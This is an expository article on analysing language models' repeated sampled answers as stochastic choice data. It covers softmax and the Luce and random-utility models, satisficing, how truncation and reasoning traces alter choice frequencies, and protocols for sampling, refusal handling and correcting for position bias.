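# Repeated Sampling of Language Models as Stochastic Choice Data

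## What does it mean to treat a model's repeated answers as choice data?

Repeated sampling treats a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time, as the subject of a choice experiment. A researcher puts one question to the model many times and counts the answers. Suppose that the question offers three options, x, y and z, and asks for exactly one of them. The researcher asks it 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, so that the text before the model never contains its earlier answers. It picks x 60 times, y 30 times and z 10 times. (The counts are illustrative, like all the numbers for x, y and z that follow.)

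Psychologists and economists have long collected counts of this kind from people, who also choose differently when they face the same options twice, and have built a family of models to explain the counts. Applying this approach to language models is newer, and has some practical interest because these programs have begun to choose for others. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes agents that buy things for their users, and argues that consumer theory now has to cover the agents as well as the users.

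In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) ran an actual experiment much like the invented one. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that it was visiting a store to buy diapers, and asked it to choose Pampers, Huggies or neither. They held Huggies at 30 cents apiece, moved Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, and asked each of the 16 resulting questions 1,000 times. Below 30 cents, the model almost always chose Pampers. At 34 cents, it chose Pampers in about half of the runs. A single run at that price would have returned one brand name without showing how evenly the model's choices were split.

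### Why the answers vary

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that repeated answers vary because of this random draw, since the probabilities for the next token are the same every time when the prompt and settings are fixed.

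Suppose that the model answers with a bare "x", "y" or "z", and that other tokens have negligible probability. Logits of 1.79 for x, 1.10 for y and 0 for z would then give the counts above, on average, since e raised to those powers is roughly 6, 3 and 1. The researcher can change the spread without touching the logits. Temperature is a number T that divides every logit before the softmax, so that, writing s(a) for the logit of option a,

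P(a) = exp(s(a)/T) / [exp(s(x)/T) + exp(s(y)/T) + exp(s(z)/T)].

At T = 1 the shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent. At T = 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2, and at T = 2 about 47, 33 and 19. As T approaches zero the model picks x every time. Sun and Zhang saw the same pattern with Pampers at 31 cents. Temperatures below 1 increased the favourite's lead, and temperatures above 1 made the shares more equal.

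Truncation is a cruder intervention because it excludes less probable tokens altogether. A top-k setting keeps only the k most probable tokens, and a top-p setting keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Setting top-k to 2, or top-p to 0.85, excludes z. x and y then share all the probability two to one, and z never appears, however many samples the researcher draws. A count of zero can therefore come from either the truncation setting or the model's scores.

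Real answers are usually longer than one letter. In Sun and Zhang's data, GPT-4o tended to begin with something like "I would choose", and the token that settled the brand came sixth on average. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the question before the choice appears. Chance then operates at every token, and an early draw can influence everything after it. The researcher still ends up with a tally of x, y and z, but each choice in it results from a series of random draws instead of one.

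### Menus, choice probabilities and three ways to explain them

The set of options on offer is a menu. The choice probability p(a, A) is the chance that the agent picks option a from menu A, and over the options in a menu these chances add up to one. Nobody observes p(x, {x, y, z}) itself. The 60 answers out of 100 are a choice frequency, which estimates it. Stochastic choice data are choice probabilities, or the frequencies that stand in for them, recorded over several menus. For x, y and z a complete set covers the full menu and the three pairs. (A menu with one option has only one possible outcome.)

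The smaller menus matter because quite different accounts of choice can agree about the full one.

Under the Luce rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, each option has a fixed positive weight, and the agent chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the menu's total weight. Weights of 6, 3 and 1 reproduce the counts for x, y and z. Removing z leaves the odds between x and y at two to one, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The rule uses the same calculation as the softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit.

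A random utility model assumes that the agent draws a complete ranking from one fixed distribution and chooses the best available option. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with the rankings xyz, zyx and yxz, written from best to worst. If the agent draws xyz 60 percent of the time, yxz 30 percent and zyx 10 percent, the shares of x, y and z on the full menu are again 60, 30 and 10 percent. But when z is removed, its whole share goes to y, because zyx ranks y second.

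A satisficing agent examines the options one at a time and takes the first whose utility reaches a fixed threshold. If none reaches it, the agent takes the best one. Suppose x and y reach the threshold and z does not, and the search order varies at random, with x ahead of y two times in three. The agent never picks z when x or y is on the menu, even if it looks at z first.

| Menu | Luce rule | Random utility | Satisficing |
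|---|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | x 60%, y 30%, z 10% | x 60%, y 30%, z 10% | x 67%, y 33%, z 0% |
| {x, y} | x 67%, y 33% | x 60%, y 40% | x 67%, y 33% |
| {x, z} | x 86%, z 14% | x 90%, z 10% | x 100%, z 0% |
| {y, z} | y 75%, z 25% | y 90%, z 10% | y 100%, z 0% |

The columns show one version of each model. Other weights, rankings or thresholds would give different numbers, and some data fit more than one model. For instance, a different distribution over rankings would reproduce the whole Luce column. A researcher can test whether any version of a model fits all the menus at once.

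### Why satisficing researchers want probabilities

Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in 1955 as a more realistic account of decision-making than the maximising agent of economic theory, who compares every option and chooses the best. The idea spread well beyond economics but was hard to test, because ordinary choice data contain only one choice from each menu, which is not enough to distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser.

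The economist Mark Dean splits the difficulty into two cases in a lecture, *Search and Satisficing* (2017). In one, the agent always searches in the same order. For example, a satisficer might like x best, find both x and y good enough, and always look at y before x. It picks y from {x, y, z}, {x, y} and {y, z}, and x from {x, z}. A maximiser who ranks y first, x second and z last would make the same choices, so the data look perfectly rational but yield the wrong ranking.

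In the other case, the search order changes from menu to menu, and the theory rules out no pattern of choices. Suppose a person picks x over y, y over z and z over x, which no maximiser with a fixed strict ranking could do. A defender of satisficing can reply that all three options were good enough and the person took whichever they saw first. Caplin and Dean (2008), in *Economic Insights from "Neuroeconomic" Data*, make the point for search models more generally. They note that if a person picks x over y once and y over x another time, the person may not have noticed x the second time.

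One remedy is to record how people search. In an experiment Dean describes in the lecture, the options were sums written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and each was worth its total in money. Subjects could change their selection at any time, and the computer recorded their choice at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to keep the best sum they had found so far selected. Their successive selections therefore showed how the search progressed. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) concluded that most subjects searched one option at a time and stopped when they found a sum they considered satisfactory. The method works, but it requires an experiment designed for the purpose.

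Choice probabilities offer an easier way to locate the threshold. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, assume that preferences and the threshold stay fixed while the search order varies at random. Repeated choices from one menu can then differ only if the menu holds at least two options that are good enough. In the satisficing column of the table, x and y have a positive share in every menu that contains them, whereas z's share is zero whenever x or y is present. A researcher who saw that pattern could place the threshold between y and z without observing the search.

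Probabilities alone do not achieve this. Aguiar and colleagues prove that if the search order can follow any distribution in each menu, satisficing fits every possible set of choice probabilities, because every option can be treated as good enough and its share as its chance of coming first in the search. Their main result therefore assumes that search orders have full support, so that every option has some chance of coming first, and that no two options have equal utility. The second assumption matters because a maximiser who was indifferent between x and y, and chose between them at random, would also produce the numbers in the satisficing column. Under both assumptions, the theory restricts which options ever receive a positive share, so the data can contradict it.

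### One person many times, or many people once

Researchers can estimate human choice probabilities by asking one person the same question repeatedly, or by asking many people once each and treating the share who give each answer as its probability. *Stochastic Choice* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) presents these as two interpretations of the same mathematics. The probabilities can describe an individual who literally randomises or a population of people with stable but different tastes. In the population case, the researcher may know how many customers bought Italian wine in one shop and how many bought French cheese in another without knowing whether they were the same customers.

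Si (2026) points out in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a 60 percent share for one option could mean that everybody chooses it with probability 0.6, or that 60 percent of people always choose it and the rest never do. In a snack experiment that Si uses as an example, subjects chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 percent. The first two figures would rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last for a single chooser whose consistency grows with the gap in utility, so that chooser should pick KitKat over Fruit Snacks more than 84 percent of the time. Yet four groups of people who never vary their choices reproduce all three figures exactly. The largest group, 58 percent of people, ranks KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, and most of the others rank Fruit Snacks first.

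Repeated choices by one person are the natural evidence for a theory about how an individual chooses, such as satisficing, but they are hard to get. Si judges that it is rarely feasible to collect rich individual frequencies over all pairs. In a well-known 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, for example, eight people faced each pair 20 times, so each person's frequencies could only be measured in steps of five percentage points. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) reanalyses these data. People also tire, remember what they said before, and may feel that they ought to vary their answers.

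A language model removes most of these obstacles. Collecting another thousand answers takes only computing time, and a fresh conversation carries no memory of the last one. For this reason, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, sent every query in an isolated session when they put menus of investment portfolios to twelve models. Repetition is unnecessary when the developer exposes token probabilities and the answer is a single token, because a researcher can then read the choice probability directly, which human studies can only approximate. Wasson and colleagues did so for five models, but they had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not provide the probabilities, and switch reasoning off in the rest. For models with hidden probabilities or long reasoning traces, counting answers remains the general method.

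### Two questions of interpretation

Although repeated answers are easy to collect, it is not settled what they describe. With people, we can only conjecture where the randomness comes from. Ok and Tserenjigmid mention imperfect attention, mistakes and a taste for randomness itself. With a model, we know that the immediate source is a random draw in the decoding software, at a temperature set by someone outside the model. If the temperature is lowered towards zero, the 60, 30 and 10 become 100 answers of x. The randomness added in decoding could be part of how the agent chooses, as a random search order is part of how a satisficer chooses, or it could be noise that the experimenter has added to a choice already made.

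It is also unclear which of the two human sources the 100 conversations resemble. They all run on the same model, which suggests one person asked 100 times. But a model can express many personas, which are stable sets of traits and values that may differ between contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that preferences over countries shift with the setting in which a model is deployed. Perhaps each conversation has the same 60 percent chance of x until the final token. Or perhaps in 60 of them the model adopts, in its opening words, a persona that would always choose x, which would make the data more like answers from many different people.

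## Does a language model's sampling rule already follow a Luce or random utility model?

A language model's sampling rule follows both models when it gives a one-token answer to a fixed prompt. The softmax at temperature T is the Luce rule with a weight of exp(u_i/T) for each option i, where u_i is the option's logit. Buchanan and Foster give a short proof that it is also a random utility model, then use logits to measure attitudes to risk. But stochastic choice data come from several menus, and therefore from several prompts, and many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The equivalence is more limited in both cases.

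### From the softmax to random utility

Imagine an agent that attaches a utility u_i to each option, adds a random shock to each utility, and picks the option with the highest total. Every round of shocks puts the options in some order, so this is one way of drawing a ranking at random. Let the total be

U_i = u_i + T·ε_i,

where the shocks ε_i are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, and T sets their size. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below a value g is exp(−exp(−g)). According to Proposition 2.1 in Buchanan and Foster, this agent picks option i with exactly the probability that the softmax gives it at temperature T.

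To see why, note that option i wins if its total beats every other total, which means that ε_j < ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/T for every other option j. Hold ε_i at some value g for the moment. Because the shocks are independent, the chance that all the other options lose is a product with one factor for each of them, and the product simplifies to

exp(−exp(−g) · S), where S is the sum of exp((u_j − u_i)/T) over all j other than i.

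The next step is to average over the possible values of g, by multiplying this expression by the Gumbel density, exp(−g) · exp(−exp(−g)), and integrating. The second factor of the density is exactly what option i would have added to the sum, since exp((u_i − u_i)/T) = 1. Write K = S + 1 for the completed sum, which now runs over all the options, and substitute t = exp(−g). The integral becomes that of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(u_i/T) gives

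P(i) = exp(u_i/T) / [sum of exp(u_j/T) over all options j],

and this is the softmax.

The result is the conditional logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s. Economists who apply it to people see only the choices, so they have to assume a distribution for the shocks and infer the utilities. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can read the utilities u_i from a single pass through the network.

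Suppose a model chooses between two options with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. The odds are four to one, so the logits differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Sampling at temperature T divides that gap by T, which raises the odds to the power 1/T. At T = 0.5 the odds become sixteen to one, which gives probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. At T = 2 they become two to one, or about 0.67 and 0.33. In the random utility version, the gap stays at 1.39, and the shocks are half as large at T = 0.5 and twice as large at T = 2 as they are at T = 1.

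Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that if the shocks were Gaussian instead of Gumbel, the agent would follow the multinomial probit rule, which has no softmax form.

The proof does not require the software to draw Gumbel shocks, however. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a simple implementation that gives each token an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the token's probability, then draws one pseudo-random number and picks the token whose interval contains it. This produces the same choice frequencies as drawing Gumbel shocks. The softmax can also be derived without shocks. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) obtains it as the solution to an optimisation problem in which the decoder chooses a whole probability distribution and the objective rewards entropy, a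 measure of spread. Because these accounts all imply the same choice frequencies, the equivalence does not settle whether the shock is part of the agent.

### One prompt, many prompts

Under the softmax, the odds of option i over option j are exp((u_i − u_j)/T), which depends on no other logit. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) therefore holds by construction within one prompt. For example, if a researcher blocks a third token by setting its logit to minus infinity, the odds between i and j do not change.

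The decoder's menu is the entire vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some probability always goes to tokens that are not answers. When Buchanan and Foster asked models to reply with A or B, most put nearly all their probability on the two letters, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter on other tokens. A researcher can discard those tokens and rescale the probabilities of A and B without changing the odds between them. Luce's Choice Axiom justifies the same step. As *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) explains it, the probability of choosing *a* from a menu equals the probability of choosing something from a smaller set that contains *a*, times the probability of choosing *a* from that smaller set.

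In a choice experiment, though, the researcher changes the menu by changing the prompt. The model then recomputes all its logits from the new text, so the logits of the old options can change. IIA across menus requires the gap between u_x and u_y to stay the same when z is added to a prompt that lists x and y, and the softmax does not guarantee this.

*RLHF and IIA* (2023), which is about training models on human preferences, has an example that shows the difference. A program has to guess somebody's favourite pet, and "dog" and "cat" get equal scores, so each has probability 1/2. If "feline" is added with the same score and the first two scores do not change, all three get probability 1/3, so "dog" becomes less likely only because a synonym for "cat" was added. A language model that reads all three words in its prompt could instead give "cat" and "feline" each half the weight of "dog", for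 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The odds of "dog" to "cat" would then change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA even though the model used the softmax both times.

The softmax alone does not restrict how choice probabilities vary across menus. At temperature T, it can reproduce any table of positive choice probabilities if the logit of option a in menu A is T times the logarithm of p(a, A). It therefore doesn't guarantee random utility either. The most basic implication of random utility is regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of an option already there. This holds because any ranking that puts x first among three options also puts it first among x and either of the others. A model whose share for x rose from 67 to 75 percent when z joined the menu would violate regularity, yet suitable logits can produce those numbers. Each prompt has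 its own random utility model, but the theory requires a single distribution over rankings for every menu.

Buchanan and Foster write in their abstract that the generation rule is a random utility model, which is correct for any single prompt. Whether a model's choices across prompts fit a Luce or random utility model is an empirical question, and they found that adding a plainly inferior portfolio often shifted the odds between the other two. Even listing the same options in a different order creates a new prompt. The logits belong to the labels A and B, so a researcher who treats them as the utilities of two portfolios is assuming that each portfolio would keep its utility if the labels were swapped.

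### Why choices reveal only a ratio

Suppose the logits do reflect a stable utility V_i. The utility has no natural unit, so Buchanan and Foster write

u_i = κ·V_i + ζ,

where κ converts utility into logits and ζ is a constant that all the options in a prompt share. The constant cancels in every comparison. What remains is the log of the odds between i and j, which equals (κ/T)·(V_i − V_j). Choices therefore depend on κ and T only through their ratio. A model with κ = 1 at temperature 1 and a model with κ = 2 at temperature 2 have identical choice probabilities on every menu, and no number of samples will distinguish them. If the temperature is known, κ follows by multiplication. If it is not, a researcher who sees choices close to fifty-fifty cannot say whether the utilities barely matter to the logits or the decoder is running hot.

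Some parameters can be estimated even when the temperature is unknown. In Buchanan and Foster's model, V_i is a portfolio's expected return minus β times a measure of its risk, where β is risk aversion. The estimated effect of return on the log odds is κ/T and that of risk is −κβ/T, so dividing the second by the first gives −β. Running menus at different temperatures would not help to estimate β, because changing the temperature rescales both effects by the same factor.

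With temperature held at 1, the estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. An extra percentage point of expected return, with the risk term unchanged, thus multiplied the odds in favour of a portfolio by about 1.04 in the first model and 4.4 in the second. The split between κ and T is partly an engineering convention, so a difference in κ between models may not reflect a difference in the strength of their preference for higher returns. For example, a developer could double every number in the last layer of a network, which would double the logits, and tell users to double the temperature as well. κ would then be twice as large, but every choice probability would be the same.

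### What truncation changes

Truncation amounts to setting the logits of the excluded tokens to minus infinity. Adding a finite shock to these logits leaves them at minus infinity, so the excluded tokens are never chosen, and the odds among the remaining tokens do not change. Ok and Tserenjigmid discuss a general Luce model with this structure, in which options have fixed weights but only those that survive a first round of elimination can be chosen.

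Truncation is a small change for a single menu, but across several menus it can violate both models even when the logits stay fixed. If x, y and z again have weights of 6, 3 and 1 in every prompt, top-k sampling with k = 2 never chooses z from the full menu but chooses it 25 percent of the time against y alone. The odds of y over z are therefore infinite in the full menu and three to one in the pair, which violates IIA.

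*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) proves that the Choice Axiom can hold even when some options have zero probability, provided that options are eliminated as consistently as a rational chooser would eliminate them. If z survives alongside y in one menu, it has to survive in every menu that contains both and from which y survives. Top-k violates this condition because adding x to the menu can eliminate z while y still survives.

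Top-p sampling can violate regularity, which every random utility model satisfies. Suppose p is 0.65 and the only options are x and y. The share of x is 67 percent, which exceeds the threshold, so the decoder discards y and always returns x. When z is added, the share of x falls to 60 percent. The decoder then has to keep y as well to get past 65 percent, and the final shares are 67 percent for x, 33 for y and 0 for z. Adding z has raised the share of y from zero to a third, even though z is never chosen.

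*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) identifies the general condition for rules that eliminate options below a threshold and then apply a logit to the rest. Such rules can satisfy regularity only if the elimination is path-independent, meaning that eliminating from the whole menu at once gives the same result as eliminating first from its parts and then from what is left. In the example, the order matters because y loses to x in the pair but survives in the full menu. Top-k with fixed logits avoids this second problem because a new option either misses the top k and changes nothing, or displaces a less probable option and reduces the others' shares.

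A top-p of 0.65 is unusually low, but ordinary settings can also remove options that a researcher would want to count. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that top-p can exclude a token with a probability of nearly 1 − p because more probable tokens already cover the required total. Samplers add to this effect by applying temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives the recommended settings for Alibaba's Qwen3 in its reasoning mode as a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. At that temperature, the shares of x, y and z go from 60, 30 and 10 percent to about 73, 23 and 4. Because x and y now add up to 96 percent, top-p removes z, which would otherwise have appeared in one answer out of ten. Widely used serving programs such as vLLM and FlashInfer also apply top-k and then top-p, according to *FlashSampling* (2026), partly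 because sorting a few candidates takes much less computation than sorting a whole vocabulary.

For this reason Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1, which keeps every token. With a lower value, a violation of IIA in their data could have come from the decoder.

### Temperature when a model reasons first

The proof concerns a single draw. An experiment can meet this condition by, for example, requiring a one-letter answer with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the model generates many tokens before it answers, and temperature affects each of them, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes of its own experiments.

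The difficulty arises even with one-letter answers, because several tokens can spell the same letter ("A", "a", or "A" with a space in front). Buchanan and Foster add up the probabilities of all such variants. Suppose that two variants of A have probability 0.25 each and the only variant of B has 0.5, so that the answers are evenly split at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the decoder squares each token's probability and rescales. The squares are 0.0625 for each variant of A and 0.25 for B, so A's share drops to a third. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest single token, which is B here because A's probability is divided between two tokens.

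Reasoning traces divide an answer's support among far more routes. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of an answer as a sum over all the traces that could lead to it:

P(answer) = sum over traces of P(trace) × P(answer, given the trace).

Repeated sampling estimates this average. Sun and Zhang prove a matching result for the token that determines the choice. The average of its probabilities over many runs converges to the true choice share, even though the text before that token differs from run to run. Their proof assumes a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

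An invented example with two traces illustrates what happens at other temperatures. The first token determines the trace, the tokens in between are certain, and the last token gives the answer, A or B. At temperature 1, trace 1 has probability 0.6 and leads to A with probability 0.45, while trace 2 has probability 0.4 and leads to A with probability 0.9. A's share is therefore 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.63.

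Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of trace 1 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The probability of A falls from 0.45 to about 0.40 within trace 1 and rises from 0.9 to about 0.99 within trace 2. The new share of A is therefore about 0.69 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 0.99 = 0.58. At temperature zero, decoding is greedy, meaning it takes the most probable token at every step. It follows trace 1 and always answers B, which was the minority answer at temperature 1.

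Applying the temperature to the answers themselves would have the opposite effect. Squaring 0.63 and 0.37 and rescaling them gives A a probability of about 0.74, which would approach 1 as the temperature fell further.

| Temperature | Share of A, temperature applied to each token | Share of A, temperature applied to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 74% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
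| 2 | 60% | 57% |

In the middle column, the favourite's share peaks at an intermediate temperature. A softmax over two fixed answer scores cannot produce this pattern, because the favourite's share can then only fall as the temperature rises. Cooling shifts probability towards trace 1 because its first token is more probable, whatever answer the trace goes on to produce.

The same fact appears in research on improving models' reasoning, where the aim is to "sharpen" a model by making its most likely outputs even more likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain that sampling each token at temperature 1/α is not the same as raising the probability of each complete output to the power α, and they call the belief that it is a common misconception. For each possible next token, low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of all the continuations and then raises the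 total to the power α, whereas sharpening complete outputs requires raising each probability to the power before adding. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to rescaling, which temperature sampling does at every token and the other method does only once, over whole outputs.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a two-token example in which sampling each token at a temperature of 1/2 differs from squaring the probabilities of complete outputs and renormalizing. The first token is a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. After a, the next token is nearly certain, and after b, two tokens are equally likely. Outputs that begin with b have a total probability of 31 percent under the first method and 21 percent under the second, because no single output that begins with b is very likely.

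A complete output includes both the trace and the answer, so sharpening outputs is different from sharpening answers. In the example with A and B, the four combinations of trace and answer have probabilities of 0.27, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.04. Squaring these and rescaling gives A about 0.65, between the 0.58 that comes from cooling each token and the 0.74 that comes from cooling the answers. Arzhantsev and colleagues argue for sharpening the answers, because the probabilities of different traces that lead to the same answer should be added together first. Their aim is better performance in mathematics and coding, but the distinction matters just as much for counting choices. All these methods agree when only one token is left to draw. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves this for the final token of any output, and the simplest case is an answer that is a single token with only one spelling.

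For such answers, a researcher can convert shares from one temperature to another after collecting the data. A share of 94 percent at T = 0.5 means odds of about sixteen to one. The odds at temperature 1 are the square root of that, four to one, which is a share of 80 percent. The same conversion would turn A's share of 58 percent into 54 percent, but the true share at temperature 1 is 63 percent. The log odds in that case do not change in proportion to 1/T, so knowing the temperature is not enough to separate κ from T. A researcher who collects choices from a reasoning model at a recommended temperature of 0.6 therefore cannot calculate from the shares alone what the model would have chosen at 1.

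Dufour and colleagues prove that the Gumbel shocks must be drawn afresh at every token to reproduce ordinary sampling over a whole output. They also analyse what happens when the same shocks persist throughout. Suppose there are two possible tokens, h and t, and the logits favour h by 0.4 at the first step and t by 0.4 at the second. With fresh shocks, the most common output is h followed by t, at 36 percent. With persistent shocks, that output drops to 20 percent, while two h's and two t's rise to 40 percent each, because the shocks favour the same token at both steps. Persistent shocks resemble a population of people with stable tastes. Under ordinary sampling, a reasoning trace is instead a long series of separate random utility choices between tokens, and the final answer depends on many of them.

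Averaging over traces can also violate IIA. Suppose that half of a model's traces end with weights of 8, 1 and 1 on x, y and z, and the other half with weights of 1, 1 and 8. Each kind of trace obeys the Luce rule. Together they choose x 45 percent of the time and y 10 percent of the time, so the odds of x over y are 4.5 to 1. If z is removed and nothing else changes, x is chosen about 69 percent of the time and y about 31 percent, and the odds fall to 2.3 to 1. The averaged choices violate IIA but fit a random utility model, because a mixture of random utility models is itself a random utility model. This inference requires the mixture to be the same for every menu. A model may produce quite different traces when it reasons about x and y alone than when z is also available, and the decoding rule does not keep the proportions of those traces fixed.

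## How should the samples be drawn, and how many are needed?

A researcher should choose the sampling settings before collecting data, because a reasoning model's choice frequencies at one temperature cannot be reliably converted to another. The basic protocol is to present each menu to a fixed version of the model in a fresh conversation, at temperature 1 and without truncating the token distribution, and to repeat this with the options in different positions. A few hundred answers per menu are enough to estimate an option's share to within about five percentage points, but ruling out rare choices takes thousands. Where the provider reveals token probabilities, they can replace much of the repeated sampling.

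### Setting up the conversation

A chat website is a poor place to collect choice data. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, explain that users often cannot adjust the sampling settings. The operator may also have added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions given to the model before the user's question and possibly hidden from the user. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, adds that memory features and saved custom instructions can contaminate the answers. An application programming interface (API) avoids most of these problems because the researcher's program sends each question and sets the temperature.

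Each question should start a new conversation. Putting several menus into one prompt saves money, but the earlier menus and answers can then influence the later ones. For researchers who do send lists, Conde and colleagues suggest sending the same items in two different orders and correlating the results. They treat a correlation below 0.96 as a likely sign of dependence. Lin warns that some research software stores replies and returns the stored copy when it receives the same question again, so a hundred copies of one answer would look like perfectly consistent choices. Lin suggests turning this feature off or adding a unique identifier to each prompt, but turning it off is better for choice data because an identifier changes the prompt and could change the logits.

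The model's version should also be held constant, since providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Lin cites evidence that GPT-4's performance on several tests changed substantially between March and June 2023. Buchanan and Foster used dated versions of most of their commercial models, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but reached Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through a name ending in "latest", which does not specify a version. An update would distort the results most if a researcher finished one menu before starting the next, because the change in the model would look like an effect of the menu. Shuffling the queries spreads the change across all the menus.

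At temperature 1, with top-p set to 1 and top-k switched off, the decoder draws each token with the probability that the model computed. If a provider does not allow these settings, the answers are still usable as choice frequencies, but they describe the model under the provider's settings.

The answer format should make the choice easy to identify. Buchanan and Foster labelled their options A and B, which are single tokens in every model they tested. They ended the prompt with "I choose Option" so that a label was the natural next token. With open-weight models, they placed these words at the start of the model's reply. They also tried randomly selected tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference. If the model reasons first, researchers can ask it to finish with a fixed sentence that names one label.

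The model will still sometimes refuse, name two options or choose nothing. Buchanan and Foster left such replies out of the choice frequencies and separately reported the share of valid replies, which was at least 96 percent for every commercial model. Asking again until the model gives a valid answer produces the same frequencies on average but hides how often it failed to choose.

Neither approach is safe if the model refuses more often when it leans towards a particular option. Suppose it leans towards x in 60 conversations and y in 40, but refuses in 30 of the 60. The valid answers are then 30 for x and 40 for y, which reverses the ranking. (The counts in this section's worked examples are illustrative.) Offering "neither" as an option, as Sun and Zhang did, turns some refusals into recorded choices but also enlarges the menu. The researcher should choose the rule for handling refusals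 before seeing the data, and keep the raw replies so that others can apply a different rule.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

At temperature zero, where decoding is greedy, a single answer per menu does not reveal the choice probabilities and might not even be repeatable. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences can change which token scores highest when two scores are close. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random draw and not the arithmetic before it.

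Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured this variation in the token probabilities themselves in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They ran each exam question through open-weight models 50 times, alongside changing sets of other questions. For about 90 percent of the tokens they tracked, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percent across the runs, and for roughly 1 percent of tokens the range reached 5 percent. The larger variations occurred where several tokens had a substantial probability. This follows from the softmax, because when the logit gap between two options changes by a small amount δ, a probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. A change of 0.02 in the gap therefore moves a probability of 50 percent by half a percentage point, but a probability of 99 percent by only about 0.02 points.

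This variation therefore matters most for close choices, which are often the interesting ones. When x and y are nearly tied, a change of half a percentage point can turn every answer from x into y at temperature zero, so the frequencies depend on what else the server is processing. At temperature 1, the same change is small compared with ordinary sampling error. The variation also affects researchers who read probabilities instead of counting answers. Sun and Zhang found that the probabilities from GPT-4o varied between runs even at temperature zero, although Wasson and colleagues write that an identical prompt returns identical values on every trial. Reading each probability several times would show how much it varies.

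### Correcting for position

Many models favour a particular label or position regardless of the option's content. Buchanan and Foster tested for this by offering the same portfolio as both option A and option B. They scored the result from 0, when one label gets all the probability, to 1, when the two labels share it equally. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, but GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000. Position can also change what a model appears to value. Wasson and colleagues used a model's choices in a set of moral dilemmas to infer its ranking of moral principles, or the pattern of violations where no ranking fitted. Reversing the order of the two situations changed the result in 26 of 30 cases.

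A simple remedy is to present each two-option menu twice, with the options swapped the second time. Let Δu be the log of the odds of A over B in the original menu and Δu′ the same quantity in the mirrored one. Buchanan and Foster take half the difference:

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu′).

Suppose that x carries label A in the original menu, that the model prefers x to y by v, and that label A adds a bonus b. Then Δu = v + b. In the mirrored menu y carries label A, so Δu′ = −v + b. Half the difference between Δu and Δu′ is v, the preference without the bonus, and half their sum is b.

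The correction can give a very different result from averaging the two shares. Suppose a model prefers x to y by four to one, and label A multiplies the odds of the option carrying it by 50. The model then chooses x 99.5 percent of the time when x is labelled A (odds of 200 to 1) and about 7 percent of the time when y is labelled A (odds of 4 to 50). The average is 53 percent, which looks like near indifference. The correction recovers the odds of four to one, or 80 percent.

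If A always comes first in the list, the correction removes the effects of label and position together. To separate them, a researcher has to vary label and position independently, for example by sometimes listing B first.

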